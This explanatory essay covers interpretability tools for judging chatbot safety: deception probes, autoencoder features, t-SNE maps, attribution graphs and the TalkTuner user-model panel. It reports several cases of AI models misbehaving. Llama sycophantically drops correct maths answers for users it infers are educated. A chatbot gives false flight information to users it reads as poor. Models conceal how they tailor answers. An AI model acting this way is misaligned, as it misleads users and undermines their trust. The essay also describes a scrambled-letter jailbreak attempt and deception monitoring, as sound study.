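Researchers trained several of the older probes on answers a model gave when told to be honest and when told to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that such probes can distinguish the two instructions even when the model's response makes no claim that could be a lie. Trait vectors also come from opposed instructions, so they may partly measure the instruction itself.

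Deception probes can also raise false alarms. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes on harmless requests, including sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, and reciting or translating a deceptive line, and the probes often flagged them as deception. A warning light driven by such a probe could needlessly alarm a mother whose son was using a chatbot to rehearse a villain's part in a school play.

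### Information that a model holds but does not use

Even a probe that detects the right property may mislead people about how the model will behave, because models often encode information that has little influence on their output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models learn to encode some properties of language incidentally, and warned against using a probe's accuracy to judge what a model relies on.

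The difference is easiest to see in a small model. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close brackets in the right order, as in ([{}]). To do this, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could also read the depth, which is the number of brackets open at each point. In harder versions of the task, the probe's estimates of depth correlated at 0.67 with the true values. Yet when the researchers erased the depth information from the place where the probe had found it, the models made no more mistakes. When they blocked the connection from a closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point.

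Further tests suggested that some of the depth information does help to set up that connection. The experiment used very simple models, but similar gaps appear in larger ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between concepts were often readable in the model Qwen3 14B, but that the directions the researchers found only weakly influenced the words it produced. In two Llama models, the same method found directions that were both readable and influential. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a probe recovered the correct answer from the model's activations for 74% of the questions the model had just answered wrongly.

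A display can show that a chatbot's activations contain information about a teenager's distress without showing that this information affects the chatbot's replies. His mother may still conclude from the display that the chatbot will respond with care. To show that the information affects the replies, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the replies change. One way to do this is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

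Information that a model doesn't use can still be useful to a viewer. If the activations contain the right answer but the model writes a wrong one, a display could warn the user. Gupta and colleagues point out that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best direction for controlling it. A display may therefore predict a behaviour correctly even if steering along the same direction fails to control it.

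### Features and their automatic labels

Trait vectors and probes can only find properties that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on a model's activations, searches for patterns without being given a list. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and tries to rebuild every activation from a few of them:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength in this activation. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and large totals of f. The second penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero.

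A feature's strength can differ considerably from a trait score. Suppose that the autoencoder has learned a politeness direction (0.6, 0.8) and a formality direction (1, 0). It can rebuild our sentence exactly as 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 4.5 × (1, 0) = (6, 2). The politeness feature has a strength of 2.5, while the trait score, which is the sentence's distance along the same direction, was 5.2. The other 2.7 comes from formality, because the two directions overlap. A politeness chart based on the trait score would therefore show a formal sentence as more polite than a chart based on the feature's strength would.

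*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several known defects in the autoencoder's dictionary, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that split or absorb one another. Features can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, so two displays of the same chatbot could show different lists of concepts.

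Features come without names, and there are too many for people to label by hand. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a language model what they have in common. They can then test the label. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues use four such tests on descriptions of neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers. In a detection test, for example, a model uses the description to pick out the passages that activate the neuron. In a simulation test, it predicts how strongly the neuron will activate.

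Labels can do badly on such tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite earlier studies in which automatic explanations of neurons often fitted poorly, or changed when researchers used a different collection of texts. They also describe a neuron in a Llama model that helps to produce the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention "John".

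A label that does well on a test can still mislead when what it describes is rare. Suppose a feature labelled "self-harm" activates on 90% of messages about self-harm and 10% of all other messages. If one message in a hundred is about self-harm, then out of 1,000 messages the feature will activate on nine that are about self-harm and 99 that are not. When a parent sees the label appear, it will be a false alarm about eleven times out of twelve.

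### The case for reading single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too mixed up to interpret. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cats and cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons have an understandable role, which poor tools and design flaws in older networks had hidden. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata concluded that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both. Cammarata estimates that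 about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic reached a compatible result by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's processing. The "John" neuron contributes the same word in the contexts of password cracking and the Gospels, even though the two topics seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

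*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton estimates researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. The number of neurons is also a practical obstacle. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

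Single neurons have some value for safety displays. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Designers using neurons would also not have to train a sparse autoencoder, and would avoid any errors it introduces. The neurons would still need labels, and a label such as "adds the word John" would not help a parent judge whether a chatbot is safe.

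### Turning activations into sentences

Reading activations has become more urgent as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to decompose whole models towards nearer-term safety work, including monitoring activations.

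The most readable output for a non-expert would be a plain sentence about what the activations contain. Huang and colleagues describe several methods that produce such a sentence by giving an activation to a second language model, which may be a copy of the first, and asking it to describe the activation. Patchscopes and SelfIE do this without extra training. LatentQA and Activation Oracles train the describing model on questions and answers about the text that produced the activations. Natural Language Autoencoders train it to write descriptions from which the original activation can be rebuilt.

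The main danger is that the describing model will invent things. It is a language model, so it can write a fluent, plausible sentence even when the activation contains little information. Such a sentence can add a motive, which a wedge can't do even when it is the wrong length. For example, a display might read, "The chatbot has identified the user as a lonely teenager and is trying to keep him talking." That sentence makes separate claims about the user's age, his loneliness and the chatbot's aim. The activation might support only the claim about age, and the others might come from stories about lonely teenagers in the describing model's training data.

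The training methods reduce this risk but don't remove it. A description that has to be good enough to rebuild the activation must contain some correct information, but it can also include false details as long as they don't spoil the reconstruction. A model trained on questions and answers may handle familiar questions well and guess at unfamiliar ones. The wording of a question can also suggest the answer, as in "What is the chatbot hiding?", which implies that it is hiding something.

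Researchers can test a description by giving the describing model an activation from an unrelated conversation and asking the same question. If it still describes a lonely teenager, the description didn't come from the activation. They can also ask about facts they already know, such as the user's stated age, and count the errors. Claims about a chatbot's aims are harder to check because there is no agreed record to compare them with.

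Huang and colleagues note that the interfaces built on these methods so far are mainly for expert auditors, who use them to look for things like hidden motivations. An auditor can run the method many times, rephrase the question and look for other evidence. A parent who saw one sentence in an app could not easily do any of this.

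## How high-dimensional states become maps and graphs

A trait score or a sentence describes one activation, while a map can show thousands as dots on a page, with similar activations close together. Suppose the chatbot's website showed the mother a map of 1,000 messages in which the harmful requests form a red cluster far from the rest. She might conclude that the chatbot recognises dangerous requests and handles them separately. The model may represent these requests very differently from the others, but the mapping software could have drawn the same cluster from a very slight difference.

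### Why a flat map must distort

A flat map of activations has to distort some distances, because activations have thousands of dimensions and distances between points in such spaces are often nearly equal. Three points on a page can all be at distance 1 from one another if they form an equilateral triangle, but no fourth point on the page can be at distance 1 from all three. Placing the four points on a square with sides of 1 leaves two pairs 1.41 apart, and placing the fourth in the middle of the triangle leaves it only 0.58 from each corner. In three dimensions, four points can be equally far apart if they form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each extra point needs another dimension, so 200 equally distant points need 199.

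Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps two directions as the map's axes and discards the rest. The first axis is the direction along which the points are most spread out, and the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. Two dots can be closer together than the activations they represent, but never further apart. A wide gap on the map is therefore real, but dots that overlap may represent activations that are far apart. If the messages differ mainly in topic and length, the map will show topic and length. The harmful requests could then be scattered across it even if the model represents harm clearly along another direction.

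Another method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), tries to keep neighbours together and largely gives up on longer distances. For each point, it gives every other point a weight:

weight = exp(−d² / 2σ²) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all the other points)

Here d is the distance between the two points, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as d grows. The user chooses a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and t-SNE adjusts σ for each point to match. It then scatters dots on a page, calculates similar weights from their positions, and moves the dots to match the two sets of weights as closely as it can.

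The size of a cluster on such a map means little, because σ is small where points are crowded and large where they are sparse. A tight group of activations and a loose one can therefore cover similar areas. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) instead links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked dots together and pushes others apart. *InfoClus* (2025) notes that both methods preserve local structure by warping larger distances. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that the distances between groups on a UMAP plot are meaningless, and that rerunning the software can give a slightly different plot.

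### Gaps and outliers

The gaps on a t-SNE map can be misleading even when the clusters are real. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved that any map with clear clusters could have come from data in which the clusters barely differ. This is because adding the same amount to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in the weight formula by the same number, which cancels out and leaves the weights unchanged.

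Suppose messages of the same kind are at distance 1 from one another, and harmful messages are at distance 3 from harmless ones. The squared distances are 1 and 9. If each message also had a lot of individual variation unrelated to harm, that could add 99 to both, making them 100 and 108. The distances would then be 10 and about 10.4. The silhouette score in the table, a standard measure of separation, is a point's average distance to the nearest other group minus its average distance to the rest of its own group, divided by the larger of the two.

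| | Within a group | Between groups | Silhouette score | t-SNE map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong separation | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | Two islands |
| After adding 99 to each squared distance | 10 | 10.4 | 0.04 | The same two islands |

Small changes to the data can also produce very different maps. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equally distant points and obtained a variety of strikingly different maps by carefully altering the squared distances by no more than about 1%. In another test, adding one point at the centre of 400 others hid two genuine clusters. UMAP showed similar instability in preliminary tests, although a single added point did less damage.

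A dangerous state may be rare, so outliers matter for safety, but t-SNE shows them poorly. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a large dataset t-SNE can't separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme that point is in the original data. In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. They also mapped 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary records. For the same reason, a parent checking a t-SNE map for strange behaviour might miss it.

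A dot in a surprising place may be accurate. In an example from *t-viSNE* (2020), an analyst sees one malignant case among benign ones, far from the other malignant cases. She suspects an error in the map, but when she compares the original measurements, she finds that the case resembles its benign neighbours on most of them.

### Checking a "harmful" island

Someone would need to find out what produced the red island before the mother relied on it. The easiest check is to redraw the map with different perplexities and random starting positions. If the island breaks up or merges with the rest, it came from the settings. If it survives, it could still exaggerate a slight difference, because the proof about gaps holds at every perplexity.

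The designer should therefore also calculate how well separated the two groups are in the original activations. If the silhouette score were 0.04, the wide gap on the page would be misleading, but the difference between the groups might still be useful. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE may help by filtering out irrelevant variation. Testing a probe on new messages would show whether harmful requests differ consistently from harmless ones.

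As with the lie-detection probes, a consistent difference may come from something that accompanies harm, such as short, blunt wording. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of similar length, style and topic would help rule this out. The designer should also say which layer the map shows and whether the island appears in other layers.

Even if the island passes all these checks, the model may not use that difference when it replies. A chatbot that answers harmful requests could have the same map as one that refuses them, so a parent would learn more from the replies.

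On some maps, each dot is a feature from a sparse autoencoder instead of a message. These maps show how similar the features' learned directions are, and they don't change with what the chatbot is doing. The number of dots on a topic depends partly on how finely the autoencoder divides it, so a large region of "danger" features does not mean the model is dangerous. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during". No single "say 'during'" feature was active on all twelve, and features became more specialised as the network that learned them grew.

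### Attribution graphs

Maps show which activations are similar, but not the steps a model takes from a question to an answer. An attribution graph diagrams those steps for one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". On the graph, one path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" and meets another from "capital" on the way to "say Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut to the answer.

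Each node in the graph is a feature, a token from the prompt, a possible output or an error. Each edge, or arrow, is one node's contribution to another, which equals the first node's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection. For example, if "Texas" has a strength of 4 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.5, that edge is worth 2. If "capital" contributes another 1.2 and an error node 0.8, the total input to "say Austin" is 4.

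The features come from a second network, which Ameisen and colleagues trained to imitate the parts of each layer that process one position in the text at a time. Replacing those parts with the imitations gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The original predicted the correct token on all of these test prompts, but didn't give it a very high probability.

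To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections, called error nodes, so that the replacement matches the original exactly. Nobody can interpret these corrections. The researchers also freeze the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, at its original values. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the result behaves identically to the original only on that input. The corrections guarantee the match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

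For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened. When they replaced "Texas" with "California", the model answered "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues found weaker support in more general tests, which made the same changes to the original model and to its corrected replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

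### What pruning and grouping leave out

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, including indirect influence through other nodes. Completeness is one of two scores researchers use to measure how much is left. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the fraction of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, giving more weight to influential nodes. In the example above, 3.2 of the 4 units reaching "say Austin" come from features, so that node's inputs are 80% complete.

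The replacement score is stricter. It is the fraction of the paths from prompt to output that pass only through features. If a path has two steps, and each gets 80% of its input from features, the replacement score is about 64%. Pruned nodes count as errors in both scores. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
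|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning generally cut the number of nodes to about a tenth while reducing completeness by only 20%. Completeness measures how much of the influence in the corrected replacement model passes through nodes that remain in the graph, and the original model may work differently. A completeness of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that the graph has a 70% chance of being right.

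A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes", such as the "Texas" box in the Dallas diagram. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the computation these simplified diagrams capture, because they often omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that identify a prompt as a maths problem. These diagrams, which a non-expert could read most easily, therefore have no completeness score.

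Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one failure that Ameisen and colleagues describe, the prompt was a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled letters to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes.

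Freezing attention causes other failures. When the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph mostly showed features for text that follows "(B)", not how the model determined that 1945 was right. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. An invented answer may depend on that suppression, which an ordinary graph would not show.

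### Updates from 2025 and 2026

Several groups have since rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings, mostly on small models. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced five organisations' joint review of this work. The review describes the graphs as "execution traces", meaning that a graph can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. It also reports that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing the important steps. By the time of the review, people had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models. Neuronpedia now also offers graphs with attention nodes for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, which addresses a gap in the original method.

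Researchers disagree about whether the second network is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that its features gave clearly better results than the model's own neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features, and traced circuits directly through the neurons.

Grouping by hand can take one to two hours per graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the job to a language model, at a cost of about five cents for a small graph. It found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. The researchers then had it annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text, and another model selected ten for people to review. Two of the ten were interesting. The reviewers were looking for surprising graphs and did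 not assess all 1,000, so this result is not a new estimate of the one-quarter success rate. The automatic labels were too coarse to capture how the model being studied does arithmetic.

The arrows can be a poor guide to what happens when a feature is removed. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed one feature at a time from small Pythia models. This changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, although the usual graph assumes the same ones stay active. Li's improved graph reduced the typical error in predicting feature strengths from 0.74 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting no change. However, it was worse than the usual graph at predicting the model's output on a grammar task.

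### How people read maps and graphs

People with professional training can still misread maps. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpreted distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve those distances. It also warns that the annotations researchers add to clusters could mislead audiences who don't know how the methods work. The red colour and "harmful" label on the mother's island are annotations of this kind.

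Controlled studies are rarer, and many have measured preferences. In *A Behavioral Investigation of Dimensionality Reduction* (2012), Lewis, Van der Maaten and de Sa asked experts and novices to rate maps of seven datasets made with nine methods, and the experts' ratings were more consistent. According to a review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), the novices preferred gradual structures, while the experts' preferences varied. In *DumbleDR* (2021), 54 people chose the maps they liked best, but most already knew about machine learning and dimensionality reduction, and all had university degrees. Neither study gives an error rate for the conclusions people drew.

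The 2025 review also cites research in which people treated mapping methods as black boxes and ignored what each method was designed to preserve. In another cited study, people preferred eye-catching maps, and how eye-catching a map was depended partly on how well separated its groups looked. Since t-SNE can exaggerate separation, a designer who chooses the map viewers like best may choose the most misleading one.

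Studies of people without training in these methods would be more relevant to parents. Jäckle, Stoffel and colleagues studied domain experts without this training in *Interpretation of Dimensionally-reduced Crime Data*, but their study was qualitative and used crime data. *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, examines how people see clusters on these maps and calls for more tests of whether the maps help them see the structure of the original data. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) evaluates one possible aid, which lets viewers point to a dot and see how far the other dots are from it in the original data. None of these studies asked people to judge whether an AI system was safe.

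The evidence about readers of attribution graphs is weaker still. Ameisen and colleagues compared their graphs with the model's behaviour but left readers to decide whether the groupings made sense. Patel and colleagues compared automatic groupings with human ones, but used language models as the judges. Neither study tested whether a non-expert can follow the arrows or notice that something is missing. Each graph describes the model's response to one message, so a parent who saw a tidy path from "self-harm" through "danger" to "refuse" might mistake it for a rule that the chatbot always follows. The chatbot might respond quite differently if her son worded the message another way.

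## Showing people what a chatbot infers about them

A chatbot's reply depends on both how a question is worded and who seems to be asking it. In 2023 Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard University, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal event. As Weaver recounts in *Inside the Black Box* (2025), ChatGPT suggested a suit and addressed Viégas as a man. When Viégas mentioned a dress, it switched to feminine forms. The assumption would have been harder to spot in English, because "you" has no gender.

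### The case for instruments

In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed giving chatbots instruments, like a car's fuel gauge or an oven's thermometer. Some dials would show the user model, which is the AI model's representation of the person it is talking to. This could include the person's age, gender and country, but also a judgement of them. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, had recently told someone, "You have not been a good user." Other dials would show the system model, which is the AI model's representation of its own behaviour, such as whether it is writing fact or fiction.

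Their main reason was that the same advice can suit one person and not another. A 53-year-old in London would want to know if a chatbot was giving clothing advice meant for a teenager in Cleveland, especially if it went on to give medical or legal advice. They also argued that a dial is useful when its reading fluctuates. A Tesla's screen shows the surrounding cars, and when they flicker between lanes, the driver can see that the system is unsure where those cars are. A chatbot's display could similarly alert a parent that the age reading keeps jumping between child and adult.

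Viégas and Wattenberg called the argument "tentative and untested". They had run no user studies and had not found either model inside a large system. They also expected some correct readings to cause trouble, such as showing a programmer that the chatbot rates their skill as low. The wedge charts of Karny and colleagues display the chatbot's own traits, so they belong to the system-model half of the proposal. The user-model half got its first full test in 2024, when Yida Chen and others in Viégas and Wattenberg's laboratory built TalkTuner.

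### How TalkTuner reads and changes the guess

TalkTuner is a panel beside a chat window that shows what LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, has inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. There are four groups for age (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), three each for education and socioeconomic status, and two for gender.

Each attribute has its own probe, which reads the model's activations after an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", is added to the conversation. The team needed conversations with users whose details they knew, so they had language models play the users. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) report in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* that a probe on the model's middle layers could tell upper-class from lower-class users with 97% accuracy.

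The 97% figure comes from tests on invented users. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) object that a language model asked to play a member of a group will mostly rely on stereotypes, so it is unclear how much of the probe's success depends on them. A later study by the TalkTuner team, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), partly answers this objection. Probes trained on invented users identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters 89.5% of the time. The team had dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation, so the panel shows every non-binary user as male or female.

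For each attribute, the panel displays only the most likely group, with a percentage. This keeps it readable but hides the runner-up. The panel would show "Middle, 40%" whether "upper" was at 38% or 30%. It also cannot show that the user has revealed nothing yet, because the probe must divide 100% among a fixed set of groups.

*What gives you away*, an August 2026 experiment, shows how much this matters. Its author trained similar probes on a small Llama model and gave the model single messages. The score in the table is the total that the probe converts into a probability.

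| Message | Score | Probability of "male" |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral question | 2.75 | 94% |
| "As a dad of three" | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| "As a mum of three" | 0 | 50% |

"Dad" and "mum" move the score by the same amount in opposite directions, but the percentage rises by less than 6 points for "dad" and falls by 44 for "mum". A user who saw "male, 94%" after asking about the weather might think something in the message had revealed their gender, when the panel was only showing the probe's default. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes with an extra "no information" group, which a display could use to leave the reading blank in such cases.

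TalkTuner's users can also change a reading and have the chatbot answer again. The software does this by steering the model with a second set of probes, which the team trained because the first set steered less well. When they steered the model towards "upper class", it recommended more expensive New York apartments and cars, and stronger steering raised the prices further. In the 2025 study, Chen and colleagues changed the user model in several chatbots while the chatbots answered 120 requests. This had the same effects as stating the user's details in the conversation. The information TalkTuner reads therefore influences the replies, which has not been tested for many displays of internal states.

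### What 19 people made of it

Nineteen people used TalkTuner and gave their opinions in interviews. Its readings of their age, gender and education improved as conversations went on, and were correct 78% of the time on average after six turns. Eight participants said they were surprised that the chatbot had such a model of them and that it was so accurate.

That 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a fixed guess would have done. For adults who have been to college, a panel that always showed "adult" and "college" would get two of the three attributes right every time. The figure also leaves out socioeconomic status, so we can't tell from the study how often the panel was right when it labelled a real person "upper class".

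Most comments on the panel were favourable. Eleven people enjoyed it and wanted to use it again, nine found it engaging, and seven said it made the chatbot more transparent. Participants liked testing the system, and some found examples of bias for themselves, such as the chatbot giving women shorter and less detailed answers than men.

Five people felt some discomfort. One disliked an AI "analyzing who I am behind the screen", while another preferred seeing and adjusting the user model to having it hidden. A third feared that the chatbot held far more information about them than the panel showed. The controls also caused a problem, because a poor person might not enjoy setting their own status to "low". Weaver also mentions a commercial worry that the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain raised in *The Atlantic*. A car dealer's chatbot could work out how much a customer is prepared to spend,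 and a panel visible only to the dealer would help the dealer.

Participants trusted the chatbot more when its guesses about them were accurate, and less when they discovered stereotyped answers. Losing trust over stereotypes seems sensible, but gaining trust from accurate guesses could mislead people, because they may trust a chatbot most where it is most likely to tell them what they want to hear. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of two weeks of everyday conversations, in which models mirrored people's political views more only if they could infer those views accurately.

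The study can't show whether the panel improved anyone's safety judgement, because it involved only one underlying model and no independent assessment of that model's safety. Five of the 19 participants (26%) mentioned discomfort, but the share of all users who would feel uneasy could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%, and participants who didn't mention discomfort may still have felt it. The study does show that users can find real faults with a display like this. In 2025 Chen and colleagues still listed the effect of such displays on trust as a question for future work.

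### Does the probe read the user or the words?

If someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce", TalkTuner's probe classifies them as wealthy. It might be responding to the user's claim to own the car or merely to the name of an expensive brand. In their 2024 talk, Viégas and Wattenberg described an experiment to test which. They took car brands ordered by average price, from Kia to Rolls-Royce, and put each into two sentences: "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car".

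A probe that responds only to words should give higher readings for expensive brands in both sentences. A probe that tracks the user should show a much larger increase in the first, because a car owned by George's friend is little evidence about the person typing. A third version, "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car", is a subtler test because a rich father is some evidence of a rich family. Viégas and Wattenberg concluded that the probe was tracking the user and not just picking up word associations.

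This result doesn't hold for every attribute. *What gives you away* also describes a probe for mood, which only partly separated the user's own emotions from the emotional tone of the conversation. If the mother's son discussed a sad novel for homework, a display based on this probe might label him as sad. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, try to avoid this confusion by tying each property to a particular person. Their method aims to recover who does which job from text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist."

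Even when the probe reads the chatbot's model of the user, that model may be wrong. Neplenbroek and colleagues simulated 14,000 conversations with three language models. In some, users stated their identity and then brought up things stereotypically associated with another group, such as a man asking about clothing design. In all three language models, stereotypes could override the user's stated gender.

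A panel that showed "female" to this man would be wrong about his gender but would correctly report the chatbot's assumption, which is the mistake he would need to see. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured these two kinds of accuracy separately in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They trained a language model to answer questions about Llama's activations during real conversations. To find out which gender Llama was assuming, they asked Llama to write the user's obituary or the summary box of a Wikipedia biography. The trained model's answers matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and Llama's assumption 73% of the time. The second figure matters more for a safety display, but TalkTuner's 78% measures accuracy about the user.

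Users could ask the chatbot what it assumes, but this is less reliable. Llama's direct guesses about gender were right 56% of the time, and Neplenbroek and colleagues cite research in which models tailored their answers but did not disclose this when asked.

### From "it thinks I am wealthy" to "it is unfair"

A user who sees "upper class, 85%" on the panel might conclude that the chatbot is unfair. Even if the reading is correct, that conclusion follows only if the inference changes the chatbot's answers in a way that disadvantages someone. Suggesting expensive hotels to a rich traveller, for example, might be good service.

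Viégas and Wattenberg's talk includes a more troubling case, in which a user in Boston asks for the best way to get to Hawaii. With the user's socioeconomic status read as "middle", the chatbot wrote that plenty of airlines offered direct or connecting flights. When the team changed the reading to "low", it wrote that there were no direct flights. The answers contradict each other, so at least one misinformed the user. The user would have had to compare the answers to discover this, because the reading alone doesn't show it. Chatbots' answers can also vary by chance, so a user who tries this comparison should repeat it several times before blaming the inferred attribute.

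Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that tailoring is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. Some wealthy users would accept the hotel recommendations, but hardly anyone would agree to receive false information about flights because they seemed poor.

A chatbot can behave worse when the panel shows a flattering inference about the user. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes a test of the model behind TalkTuner on grade-school maths problems. The model almost always gave in and abandoned a correct answer when it represented the user as educated, but usually kept the answer when it represented the user as uneducated. Someone who saw "college, 90%" on the panel would have little reason to suspect this. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* connects the user model to safety more directly,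 because whether a chatbot refuses a request can depend on how it represents the user.

A reading of "adolescent" would not assure the mother that the chatbot treats her son with more care. A reading of "adult" would be a clearer warning, since any protection that depends on recognising a minor might then fail. *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) suggests that dashboards with controls may be especially important for keeping children safe. But a fourteen-year-old with access to the controls could set his age to "adult".

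### What researchers learned next

Later studies found that chatbots infer users' demographic details from very little evidence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on messages in which people stated their demographic details. In four open models, the same probes also produced predictions from names and occupations alone. In *What gives you away*, adding one emoji to a message changed the gender reading in 15% of cases, always from male to female. Adding luxury terms such as "five-star" changed the socioeconomic reading in 6 of 10 messages, while budget terms such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. Users who see these readings change after such small edits might reasonably trust them less, as Viégas and Wattenberg hoped in 2023.

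Correcting a chatbot's model of the user may be more useful than displaying it. When a user had stated an identity, Neplenbroek and colleagues used a probe to steer the chatbot back towards that identity, which countered the effect of the stereotypes. The user doesn't have to notice the error or use a control, but the method only works for details the user is willing to state.

Many chatbots now also keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. In the study that MIT LIDS reports, the conversation history made four of five models more agreeable, but a condensed user profile in the model's memory had the largest effect. This profile is ordinary text, so a company could let people read and edit it without using probes. People would still need a panel like TalkTuner to see inferences that never reach the profile.

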